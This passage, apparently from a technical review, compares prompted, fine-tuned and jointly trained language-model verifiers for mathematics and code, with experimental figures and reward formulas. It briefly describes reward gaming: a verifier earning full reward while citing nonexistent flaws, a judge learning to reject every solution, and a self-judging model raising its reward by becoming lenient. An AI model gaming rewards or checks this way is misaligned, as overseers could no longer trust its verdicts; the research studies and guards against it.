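A program that compares final answers rejects some correct answers in an unusual format and accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Zhang and colleagues therefore also added a stricter filter, which kept the rationales for a solution only if more than half of them agreed with the program's verdict. Training on several rationales per solution helped too, perhaps because they contain different errors.

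The copy has to judge new problems that have no reference. If its training input included one, it could learn to compare two final answers, which is useless when there is only one. The reference is therefore left out of the training input, but it still affects the wording of the output. The verifiers of Zhang and colleagues write "Expected Answer" at each step, as if copying from a reference, but they have to work out that answer themselves.

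Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge competition proofs, one with a reference (a marking guide) in the input and one without. They then gave both versions the guide and tested them on 204 proofs from a different source. They measured F1, which is high only if a verifier accepts most correct proofs and few wrong ones. The version trained without the guide scored 73.4, compared with 56.7 for the version trained with it.

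### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPT-4o's rationales and compared it as a verifier with the unchanged model, which was given a two-example prompt. On MATH, the fine-tuned verifier matched the prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, and its best result was also higher.

Compute was measured as S(1 + λV), where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of verdicts per solution, and λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. The fine-tuned verifier had a λ of 2, because it imitates GPT-4o's long rationales, and the prompted one had a λ of 1. For example, 8 solutions with 4 fine-tuned verdicts each take 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 units. Sixteen times as much compute, 1,152 units, is enough for 32 solutions with 35 prompted verdicts each. A fine-tuned verdict takes twice as much compute as a prompted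 one, but it is reliable enough that the system needs far fewer of them.

This factor of 16 reflects more than practice at judging, because GPT-4o's rationales could also teach the small Llama mathematics. In addition, the training problems came from the same collection as the test problems, and the fine-tuned verifier could use up to 2,048 tokens per verdict, compared with 1,024 for the prompted one. Singhi and colleagues did not report results for a third verifier trained on rationales that Llama itself wrote while seeing the reference. That comparison would have separated the effect of practice from that of outside knowledge.

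The quality of the baseline is uncertain too, because the appendix prints the prompt for solving problems, apparently by mistake, instead of the two-example judging prompt. A weak judging prompt would make fine-tuning look better than it is.

### Small verifiers against a larger prompted model

In the best-known result from Zhang and colleagues (2024), Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K test problem, and a fine-tuned Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters chose among them. The share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. But 73% is the accuracy of a single attempt, so the rise measures the value of having a verifier at all.

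One comparison of fine-tuning with prompting used the same solutions and the same number of rationales for both kinds of judge. Fine-tuned Gemma verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters all chose among the solutions better than a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, although Gemini was the more capable model.

Gemini had also written the rationales that the Gemma models learned from, so the small models outperformed their own teacher. Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote the training rationales, but not when it acted as the prompted judge. The added skill probably came from the correct answers, which were used to guide the rationales and then to filter them. Unlike Singhi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not need a teacher stronger than the generator.

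The GSM8K test also doesn't measure self-verification, because Gemini solved the problems and Gemma judged the solutions. Gemma may detect mistakes that Gemini tends to repeat when checking its own work. A copy of Gemini fine-tuned on the same rationales might have judged better because it is more capable, or worse because it is prone to the same mistakes as the solver.

Two tasks in the same paper do use one model as both solver and checker. Gemma-2B sorted words alphabetically or joined the last letters of several words, and a Gemma-2B fine-tuned as a verifier judged the results. Average success rose from 5% to 45.3%, almost as high as if a perfect judge had chosen from the same solutions. A prompted Gemma-2B did worse as a judge. The verifier was trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six. These tasks are close to a best case, though, because a program wrote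 the training rationales without errors and the checks are mechanical. To reject "apple, courage, cell" as a sorted list, the verifier only has to compare each word with the next.

The verifiers trained only on grade-school problems also helped with harder ones. They raised Gemini's success on 500 MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%, with 32 solutions per problem, and on abstract algebra questions from 37.9% to 53.5%. A verifier trained on the same problems but with a scoring layer reached 50% on the algebra questions, so most of that gain did not depend on written rationales.

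One MATH example suggests that this transfer is imperfect. A solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The verifier with the scoring layer gave it 0.827, while the generative verifier gave it 0.438, averaged over its rationales. That is low enough for a good competing solution to outrank it, but it suggests that many of the rationales missed the error.

Singhi and colleagues also found that training transfers to another benchmark. Their Llama verifier, trained on MATH, achieved almost twice the success rate of majority voting on AIME 2024, but used far more compute. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model of that generation solves few of them, so the gain may be only a few problems.

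### Training on labels alone

A model trained only on labels can't gain knowledge from a teacher's rationales. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B this way with reinforcement learning, on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked as right or wrong. The model wrote its own rationale for each proof and received a reward if its verdict matched the mark.

They tested it on the 204 proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions to those 19 problems reached the right answer. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and all other figures are percentages.

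| Prompt | Training | Proofs: precision / recall | Proofs: F1 | Final answers: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | None | 22.9 / 100.0 | 37.2 | 60.4 / 67.4 |
| Lenient | Reinforcement learning | 54.0 / 94.6 | 68.8 | 62.6 / 17.2 |
| Strict | None | 57.6 / 87.1 | 69.3 | 64.9 / 15.5 |
| Strict | Reinforcement learning | 49.7 / 95.8 | 65.4 | 66.3 / 22.7 |

With the lenient prompt, training nearly doubled F1. But the untrained model did just as well with the strict prompt, and training did not improve on that score. On the final answers, training made the model hardly more precise with the lenient prompt, and the model now rejected most correct solutions, much as the untrained model had with the strict prompt.

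So the training seems mainly to have made the model stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, and suggested that the model had learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications, more than faults in the mathematics. Changing the prompt's wording achieved about as much as a training run on 128 GPUs. After training, though, the choice of prompt mattered much less, which is a practical advantage.

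They also found that a test on proofs from the training collection can overstate a fine-tuned verifier's ability. A small classifier that does not reason about the proofs got 75.3% of the verdicts right on the collection's test portion, ahead of a prompted Claude Sonnet 4 at 70.6%. A crude rule got 65.1%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. The rule rejected every problem that contained the word "triangle" and accepted the others only if the text contained a row of dashes. It worked because language models often failed at geometry, and because the models that wrote the best proofs tended to separate sections with dashes. Fine-tuning on such data can teach a verifier these shortcuts.

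Training on labels also leaves the content of the rationale unsupervised. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier trained from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 to match mathematicians' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for proofs. If the mathematicians gave a proof s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. The verifier could therefore get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing a nonexistent flaw. Filtering a teacher's rationales by verdict has the same weakness.

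To close this gap, they trained a second judge to rate whether the cited flaws were real, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate. Since the second judge's rating was also part of the reward, the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

Shao and colleagues had a reason to train a verifier instead of prompting one. When they prompted their proof generator to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to label the proof correct even where the trained verifier easily found flaws. The generator might have assessed the proof more accurately in a separate call.

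### Adapters as a middle course

The usual type of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds a correction to some of the matrices in the network. If W is such a matrix and x its input, the output becomes

y = Wx + s·B(Ax),

where s is a fixed scale. A turns the input into a short vector of r numbers, and B turns that vector back into one of full length. Training adjusts only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with r = 32 contain about 262,000 between them, or 1.6% as many.

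Singhi and colleagues trained their verifiers with LoRA, so their copies of Llama and Qwen differ from the generators only by an adapter. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 16 gigabytes, and an adapter 1% of that size takes 0.16 gigabytes.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Kim et al., 2026) compared prompting against an adapter on one model, LLaDA-8B-Base fine-tuned on GSM8K. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked positions in a text instead of always writing from left to right. After each block of 32 tokens, a verifier scored the partial solution. If the score was low, the model wrote four alternatives to the block and the system kept the best.

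Without a verifier, the model solved 68.7% of the GSM8K test problems. Using its own prompted Yes or No as the score slightly reduced accuracy, to 67.9%. Oh and colleagues then trained a small scoring network on the model's unchanged internal states, which raised accuracy to 74.2%. Training an adapter along with the scoring network raised it to 78.8%. They trained on 8,000 of the model's own solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right.

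This gain of almost 11 points over prompting involved no teacher, so it is better evidence than the factor of 16 that training itself helps. The 74.2% also indicates that the model's internal states held information about correctness that was missing from its prompted answers. However, the adapter produced only a number, with no rationale, and the prompted judge was a base model with no general training in following instructions. A modern instruction-tuned model would probably be harder to beat.

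An adapter saves storage, but the judging call may still have to process the whole solution again, because the adapter changes the model's internal states from the first adapted layer onwards. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) avoids part of this work with an adapter that affects only the upper layers, so the generator and the checker share the computation in the lower ones. Its checker labels text for safety, but the same design could in principle be used to verify mathematical solutions.

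### Keeping a fine-tuned verifier up to date

The mistakes in a verifier's training data come from a particular generator, and a new generator may make different ones. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *V-STaR* by adding to the verifier's data over three rounds. They trained Llama 2 models on the models' own correct solutions, sampled 16 new solutions per problem from each improved generator, and added both the right and the wrong ones to the data. The later generators made subtler mistakes, which gave the verifier harder examples.

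Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured what happens without such updates. They trained judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters to pick the correct answer from two written by the same model. The training answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition problems. Every judge was less accurate on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

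Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them, so part of that drop came from outdated training. The rest could be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Judges with newer training data still handled the older answers well. The judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from familiar models.

A verifier may remain effective after a small change of generator. Oh and colleagues applied verifiers trained on the fine-tuned LLaDA to the original version, and the original's average over five mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 38.0%.

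Changing the criteria is harder with a fine-tuned judge than with a prompted one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's formats, such as scoring one answer or choosing between two. Each was comparable to GPT-4 in its own format but much worse in the others. GPT-4, which was only prompted, did well in all of them.

This specialisation affects only the copy, since the generator keeps its own weights. Training on verdicts also doesn't necessarily damage other skills. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them.

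| | Prompted verifier | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and teacher | A few hundred labelled solutions to choose and test a prompt | Thousands of labelled solutions, often with a teacher and reference solutions |
| Storage | Nothing beyond the generator | A second copy, or an adapter of about 1% of its size |
| Harder problems | Limited by the model's existing ability | Gains carried over from GSM8K to MATH and from MATH to AIME |
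| New generator | Judging changes with the generator and needs a new test | Accuracy falls on stronger models' answers until retraining |
| General ability | Unchanged | The copy may fail in other formats; the generator is unaffected |
| New criteria | Edit the prompt | Collect new examples and train again |

### When a prompt is enough

V and colleagues noted in their 2025 survey that prompted judges often trailed fine-tuned ones on reasoning tasks. Larger models narrow the gap. Singhi and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32B as judges without training them for it, and both eventually chose better answers than a majority vote did. Llama gained 1.7 points on MATH (128 problems) and 2.5 points on graduate-level science questions (64 problems), while QwQ gained 2.5 points on AIME 2025 (30 problems). Each gain amounts to about two problems or fewer. Fine-tuning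 the models to judge might have added more.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. With ordinary prompts, average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

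The smaller models did worse mostly because they accepted flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated a faulty step and approved it, or filled in a missing argument without counting the gap as an error. One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues developed makes use of this second tendency by having the model repair the proof and reject it if any repair was necessary.

Naik and colleagues' final method makes 12 calls per proof, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts the proof if at least eight approve it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with or above the two frontier models. The method used no training and worked on all four open models, although they had developed it on only one, GPT-OSS-120B.

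The method did use labels, however. An AI coding agent wrote and revised the prompts over many rounds, testing them on 200 graded proofs, and Naik and colleagues chose the final prompts using another 400. GPT-5 Mini had also marked the errors in the flawed proofs with access to the correct proofs, much as a teacher model does for fine-tuning. The method therefore replaces a large training set with a small labelled set and a search over prompt wordings, and each verdict takes 12 model calls.

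Strong models also need this kind of testing. A version of the strict prompt that had worked best for Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because the model began rejecting correct proofs.

Strong models can also fail the opposite way, by accepting flawed proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that the weaker GPT-OSS wrote for two very hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven, and all seven contained critical errors. Neither a vote over five verdicts nor a correct solution in the prompt fixed this.

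## Training one set of weights for both roles

Fine-tuning a copy of the model as a verifier leaves the generator unchanged. When a single set of weights is trained on both tasks, every update for one role also changes the other. This avoids storing a second copy and keeps the verifier from lagging behind the generator. Training for one role may damage the other, but it may also help, and several research teams report that it does.

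### A mixed supervised loss

In 2024, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained their Gemma verifiers on the sum of two losses:

L = L_judge + α × L_solve.

L_judge is the usual fine-tuning loss on rationales and verdicts, and L_solve is the same loss on correct solutions, with only the problem as input. Wrong solutions appear only as inputs to judging examples, so the model is not trained to generate them. Setting α to zero trains the model only as a verifier. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues set α to 1/3 for their two word-manipulation tasks and 1/4 for GSM8K.

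Adding solutions to the training data improved judging on every task, whether or not the verifier wrote a rationale. But with a Gemma-7B verifier on GSM8K, intermediate values of α worked best and large ones made judging worse.

Adding judging rationales to a generator's training data also improved its solving, raising its coverage above that of a generator trained only on correct solutions. The gain was larger on the word tasks, where the rationales were flawless, than on GSM8K, where some contained errors.

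This is weaker evidence than it looks, because coverage can rise when solutions become more varied, even if a single attempt is no more likely to be right. A rationale may also contain most of a worked solution. In the cable-subscription problem, for example, the verifier rejected 42 dollars by working out the correct saving of 34. Training on judging data of this kind is therefore partly practice at solving, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that extra practice from the effect of practice at judging.

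### Two rewards from one batch

In supervised training, the model imitates texts that someone has already chosen. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of solutions to the same problem and gives each an advantage:

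Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first kind and lowers it for the second. If all eight are right or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

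The operator now has eight labelled solutions, which can also serve as training data for a judge. The model can read the problem and one of the solutions, write a verdict, and earn a second reward if the verdict matches the label. The solutions are on-policy, meaning the current version of the model wrote them, so they contain the mistakes that version makes.

The labels require no extra work, but generating the verdicts takes more passes through the model. *FABSVer* (2026) calculates that with N problems, k solutions to each and m verdicts on each solution, the number of passes grows from N·k to N·k·(1 + m). For 128 problems with eight solutions each and one verdict per solution, that is 2,048 passes instead of 1,024. *FABSVer* avoids the extra passes by having the model write the solution and the verdict in one output, rather than judge in a separate call. Other designs keep the separate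 call and reduce computation in other ways.

### How a verdict earns its reward

The cheapest option is to train the model on a one-word verdict. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, published in May 2025, Sareen, Moss and colleagues maximised

J = J_solve + w × J_judge,

where J_solve is the usual reinforcement learning objective and J_judge is the average log-probability of the right word, Yes or No, after each solution. The judging part is ordinary supervised learning on solutions that the solving part has produced anyway, so the model generates no additional text. Each batch contains both tasks, and the program repeats examples with the rarer label until Yes and No are equally common.

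Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on MATH to both solve problems and verify solutions. It then chose among its own solutions by weighted voting, which adds up the verifier scores for all solutions with the same answer. With 512 solutions per problem on MATH-500, it was 4 points more accurate than a model trained only to solve and then prompted to judge. On graduate-level physics questions, the difference was more than 10 points. However, the prompted model was a weak baseline because it also had to answer Yes or No without writing a rationale.

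Sareen and colleagues made two other comparisons that are more informative about sharing weights. They trained a separate verifier on solutions logged from the same run, and it judged about as well as the shared model, so sharing weights had little effect on judging accuracy. They also had the shared model judge with an added scoring layer instead of the words Yes and No, and it became worse at both solving and judging.

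The system also uses the scores to decide how long the model should think. It starts with solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. If the leading answer scores below a threshold, it tries again with up to 2,048 tokens and then 4,096, so only the harder problems get long attempts.

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (June 2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model for both solving and judging, and let it write a rationale before its verdict. Each batch mixes ordinary problems with judging tasks, and GRPO treats both the same way.

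A plain reward of 1 for each right verdict worked badly in training, because correct solutions come to dominate the data as the model improves. If six of eight solutions are correct, a judge that always answers Yes gets an average reward of 0.75. The revised reward is larger for right verdicts on whichever kind of solution is rarer. The reward for accepting a correct solution is twice the share of wrong solutions in the group, here 2 × 2/8 = 0.5, and the reward for rejecting a wrong one is twice the share of correct solutions, here 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. Always answering Yes or always answering No now gets an average of 0.375, while a perfect judge gets 0.75. The change clearly improved judging in a 7-billion-parameter model and helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model less.

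After joint training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B judged 87.2% of the trained model's MATH-500 solutions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the original model. But the trained model solves 83.6% of these problems, so a judge that accepted every solution would score about 84%. The smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, judged 56.7% of its own AIME 2024 solutions correctly, up from 38.0% before training. It solves 43% of those problems, so rejecting every solution would have done equally well.

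V1-PairRL, which Singh and colleagues published in March 2026, trains the model to score two of its own programs at a time. The system rescales each score v to lie between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, a program contributes 1 − |v − y| to the reward when v is within 0.2 of y, and nothing otherwise. The reward is the average of the two contributions. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the correct program and 0.3 to the wrong one. The first contributes 0.9 and the second nothing, so the reward is 0.45. Lowering the second score to 0.1 would double the reward to 0.9. The 0.2 cut-off keeps the model from settling on a score of 0.5 for every program.

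Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems for 150 steps. For each problem, the version trained only to solve wrote eight solutions, while the jointly trained versions wrote four solutions and four judgements. With 16 candidate programs per problem, the version trained jointly on pairwise judging reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 47.4% for the one trained jointly on pointwise judging. Its lead was 6.8 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 7.3 on CodeContests.

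These gaps combine the effect of training with the effect of comparing programs at test time, which helps even a model with no training as a judge. To isolate the effect of training, Singh and colleagues also had the solving-only model choose programs by the same tournament, with the same number of comparisons. The jointly trained model still led, by 3.6 points on one of the LiveCodeBench sets, so a good part of the 6.5-point gap on version 5 probably comes from the tournament.

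### How recent the solutions need to be

Judging only on-policy solutions is not always convenient. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead drew judging tasks from a buffer of solutions from the last 60 training steps. A window of 20 steps made training less stable, and longer windows led to lower judging accuracy late in training, although the differences were small.

Singh and colleagues tested a much larger delay. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write eight solutions per problem before training began, and used only these for the judging tasks. This model did worse on all three programming benchmarks than the one that judged its current solutions. This fits the finding that fine-tuned judges lose accuracy on answers from newer models.

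Judging solutions from an older generator seems to be easier. Sareen and colleagues used their trained model to score solutions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was right on 34.1% of single attempts, compared with 58.6% after training. Voting weighted by these scores beat a majority vote by 5 points. With enough samples, the old generator and the new verifier together came close to the fully trained system.

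### Revising only after a negative verdict

A verdict can also determine what the model does next. In *PAG* (first appeared June 2025), Jiang, Xiong and colleagues trained a model to solve a problem, judge its solution in the same conversation, and write a second solution only if it judged the first one wrong. The name stands for "policy as generative verifier", where "policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.

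Earlier methods had the model revise every answer. Models trained this way soon learn to repeat their first answer with small changes, because changing a correct answer loses the reward. Jiang and colleagues prevented this by making revision depend on the verdict. When they removed that condition and made their model always revise, its second answers quickly stopped differing from its first.

Each turn is trained only on its own reward. If the judge were also rewarded when a second attempt succeeded, it would get more reward by rejecting correct solutions, and in one experiment it did end up rejecting everything.

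Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 38.3% over four mathematics benchmarks after any revision. A model trained only to solve reached 35.5% when given a second attempt, and the best of the methods that always revise reached 37.4%. Jiang and colleagues also gave a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and scaled the advantages separately for each role. Together, these refinements added only half a point on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

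The model's accuracy in judging its own MATH-500 solutions rose from 47.5% to 90.7%. Accepting every solution would have scored about 80%, so this result is more convincing than the 87.2% of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. But the starting figure is suspiciously low. The untrained model accepted 57.8% of correct solutions and rejected only 14.3% of wrong ones, which is worse than ignoring the solution and answering at random. It probably often failed to give a verdict in the required form, and learning to do so may account for part of the improvement.

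After training, the model judged its own solutions well, but its final answers improved only modestly. It accepted 94.2% of its correct solutions and rejected 76.4% of its wrong ones. On 500 problems with a first-attempt accuracy of 80.3%, it would therefore send back about 75 of 98 wrong solutions and 23 of 402 correct ones. Accuracy after revision was 82.3%, a net gain of ten problems, and the model could not repair many of the mistakes it recognised.

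### Proofs, where no program can check the answer

All of these designs rely on a program to label the solutions. A proof has no final answer for a program to compare, so Shao and colleagues had to train a verifier before they could train a generator. They trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, in rounds, each time training the verifier first and then starting the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that they had fine-tuned on selected outputs from both roles.

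While the generator trains, a separate copy of the verifier scores its work. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis of that proof, with a score of its own. Provided that the output has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gave its own proof, and m rates the faults named in the analysis, as in the verifier's own training. If the proof is worthless and the analysis is sound, the generator earns 0.24 for scoring the proof as a failure and nothing for scoring it as perfect. For a proof with minor gaps, the total is 0.62 with an accurate analysis and at most 0.50 if the generator scores the proof as perfect. A complete proof with an accurate analysis earns 1. The generator therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

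As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and labelling the proofs took longer. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and further model calls check whether the faults it reports are real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

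For the hardest competition problems, the final generator both wrote and checked the proofs. It began by writing 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then used the analyses to rewrite the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

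One set of weights can perform both roles at a high level. It is harder to tell how much the self-analysis contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained only to write proofs. In a smaller test, on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the proofs that the model itself scored highest were much better than its average proof. But their own verifier graded those proofs, and the generator had started from a verifier's weights, so the two may miss the same errors.

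### Whether practice at judging improves solving

If a model learns something about the problems themselves from judging, its first attempts should improve even when it isn't asked to judge. The table compares first attempts after joint training with those after solving-only training.

| Design | When the model trains on judging | Model | Change in first-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sareen and colleagues | In every update, on one-word verdicts | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Small gain with one algorithm, loss of up to 19 points with another |
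| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | In the same batches, on recent solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81.4% to 83.6% on MATH-500 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | In the same batches, on recent solutions | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7% to 43.0% on AIME 2024 |
| Jiang and colleagues | In the turn after each solution | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.7% to 36.3% over four benchmarks |
| Singh and colleagues | In every step, on pairs of current solutions | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gains of 2.7 to 8.7 points on three benchmarks |
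| Shao and colleagues | In turn, verifier first | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No solving-only comparison |

Singh and colleagues report the most striking gains, because their jointly trained model was trained on half as many solutions as the solving-only model. They also found that training the solving-only model for longer with fewer solutions per problem did not help. The gains in the other experiments are mostly small and uneven. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang, Xu and colleagues lost almost 2 points on a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

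The loss in the first row is a serious counterexample. When Sareen and colleagues increased the weight w with GRPO, judging accuracy rose from about 50% (chance on their balanced test) to about 80%, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to about 35%. They then tried leave-one-out PPO, a similar algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other solutions and does not divide by the standard deviation. Judging improved just as much, and solving was best at a weight of about 1. Training a model to judge can thus help or hurt its solving, depending on the training algorithm, and it is not obvious why.

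Better first attempts do not prove that a skill has passed from one role to the other. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment with a separate verifier whose weights stayed fixed. The generator wrote a solution, received criticism, revised, and was rewarded only for the final answer. Its first attempts also improved, even without a verifier at test time. Since the generator was never trained as a judge, practice in using good criticism must have been enough. The same could explain part of the gain in *PAG*, where the model also practises revising.

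### Training only to judge

Training a model on judging alone gives a cleaner test. Chen, Wang and colleagues did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, published in February 2026, with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. At each step the model solved a batch of problems, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong. The program dropped malformed solutions and problems that the model never solved, then picked equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a wide range of problems. Only the model's verdicts on these solutions earned a reward. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies for the same 1,000 steps on solving alone or on both tasks. They measured average first-attempt accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

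| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging for 400 steps, then solving for 600 | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases of solving and judging | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Models that were never rewarded for correct solutions solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve them. Their solutions were also shorter. At 7 billion parameters, they averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for the solving-only model.

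Chen and colleagues attribute this to better error detection during reasoning. To test the idea, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the original model or the one trained to solve. But some of the accuracy may have a simpler explanation. A model often has to solve a problem to tell whether an answer is right, so rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards correct solutions.

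The averages combine very different results on individual benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the judging-only model scored 3.8 points higher than the solving-only model on MATH-500 but 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025. The solving-only model may also be a weak baseline. It scored 70.9% on MATH-500, while Jiang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the same Qwen model before further training and 79.5% after solving-only training on the same problem collection. The two teams evidently evaluate differently, since their scores on another benchmark, Minerva, also differ by about 10 points. Still, matching this baseline does not show that training on judging can generally replace training on solving.

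### Whether practice at solving improves judging

In the opposite direction, Chen and colleagues report that training to solve does not bring a corresponding improvement in judging. The results for their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, clearly support this. Its accuracy in judging solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose only from 45.6% to 46.0% after solving-only training, compared with 62.3% after judging-only training. The 3-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy fell from 59.8% to 55.2% after training to solve.

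The largest model does not fit the pattern. Solving-only training raised its judging accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as judging-only training, which reached 69.5%. Perhaps a model has to be fairly capable before better solving helps it judge, but three models are too few to establish that. Results were also mixed in the earlier comparison of Qwen3-4B variants, where some kinds of training on solving improved a prompted judge and others harmed it.

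Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that adding solutions to the training data improved judging on every task. The two results are compatible because their model was also learning to judge, whereas Chen and colleagues trained on solving instead of judging. Knowing what correct solutions look like may help a model that is learning to judge, but may not be enough on its own to teach it to judge.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect the skills to move together. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that learning to verify need not require learning to generate. The theorem concerns implicit reward models, which score a solution by how much training has changed its probability:

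score = β × log(p_after / p_before),

where β is a positive constant. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct solution from one in a trillion to one in a billion, and leaves that of a wrong solution at one in a thousand. The correct solution now has the higher score, but the model will still almost never write it. A model that writes its verdict as text has at least as much freedom, because nothing in the judging loss refers to the probability of writing the solution. The theorem shows only that the two abilities can come apart. It does not predict what ordinary training will do, and in most of the experiments above, training on judging did help solving somewhat.

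### When to train each role

Chen and colleagues got their best results at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters by alternating between solving and judging phases. Mixing both tasks into every training step, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues had done, was worse at all three model sizes. Chen and colleagues believe that the solving objective dominates when both tasks share a step.

The evidence for alternation is weak at the largest model size. Its 3.1-point advantage over mixing comes mainly from AIME 2025 and the American Mathematics Competitions, two small sets on which a few problems make a large difference. Mixing was slightly ahead on the much larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Zhang, Xu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues also reported gains with mixing, so the schedule probably matters less than a sensible balance between the tasks.

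Chen and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters. But Meituan, the Chinese company where several of them work, has used self-verification in training a much larger production model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601.

In nearly all of these designs, a program with access to the right answer supplies both rewards, and Shao and colleagues used a separate copy of the verifier. But *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when the model's own verdicts become the reward for its solutions, an update to the shared weights can raise the reward simply by making the judge more lenient.

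## How training on one's own verdicts can fail, and the safeguards

Most jointly trained models earn both of their rewards from known answers. If s is a solution, v the model's verdict on it and a the known answer, *FABSVer* writes the total reward as

r_solve(s, a) + r_judge(v, s, a).

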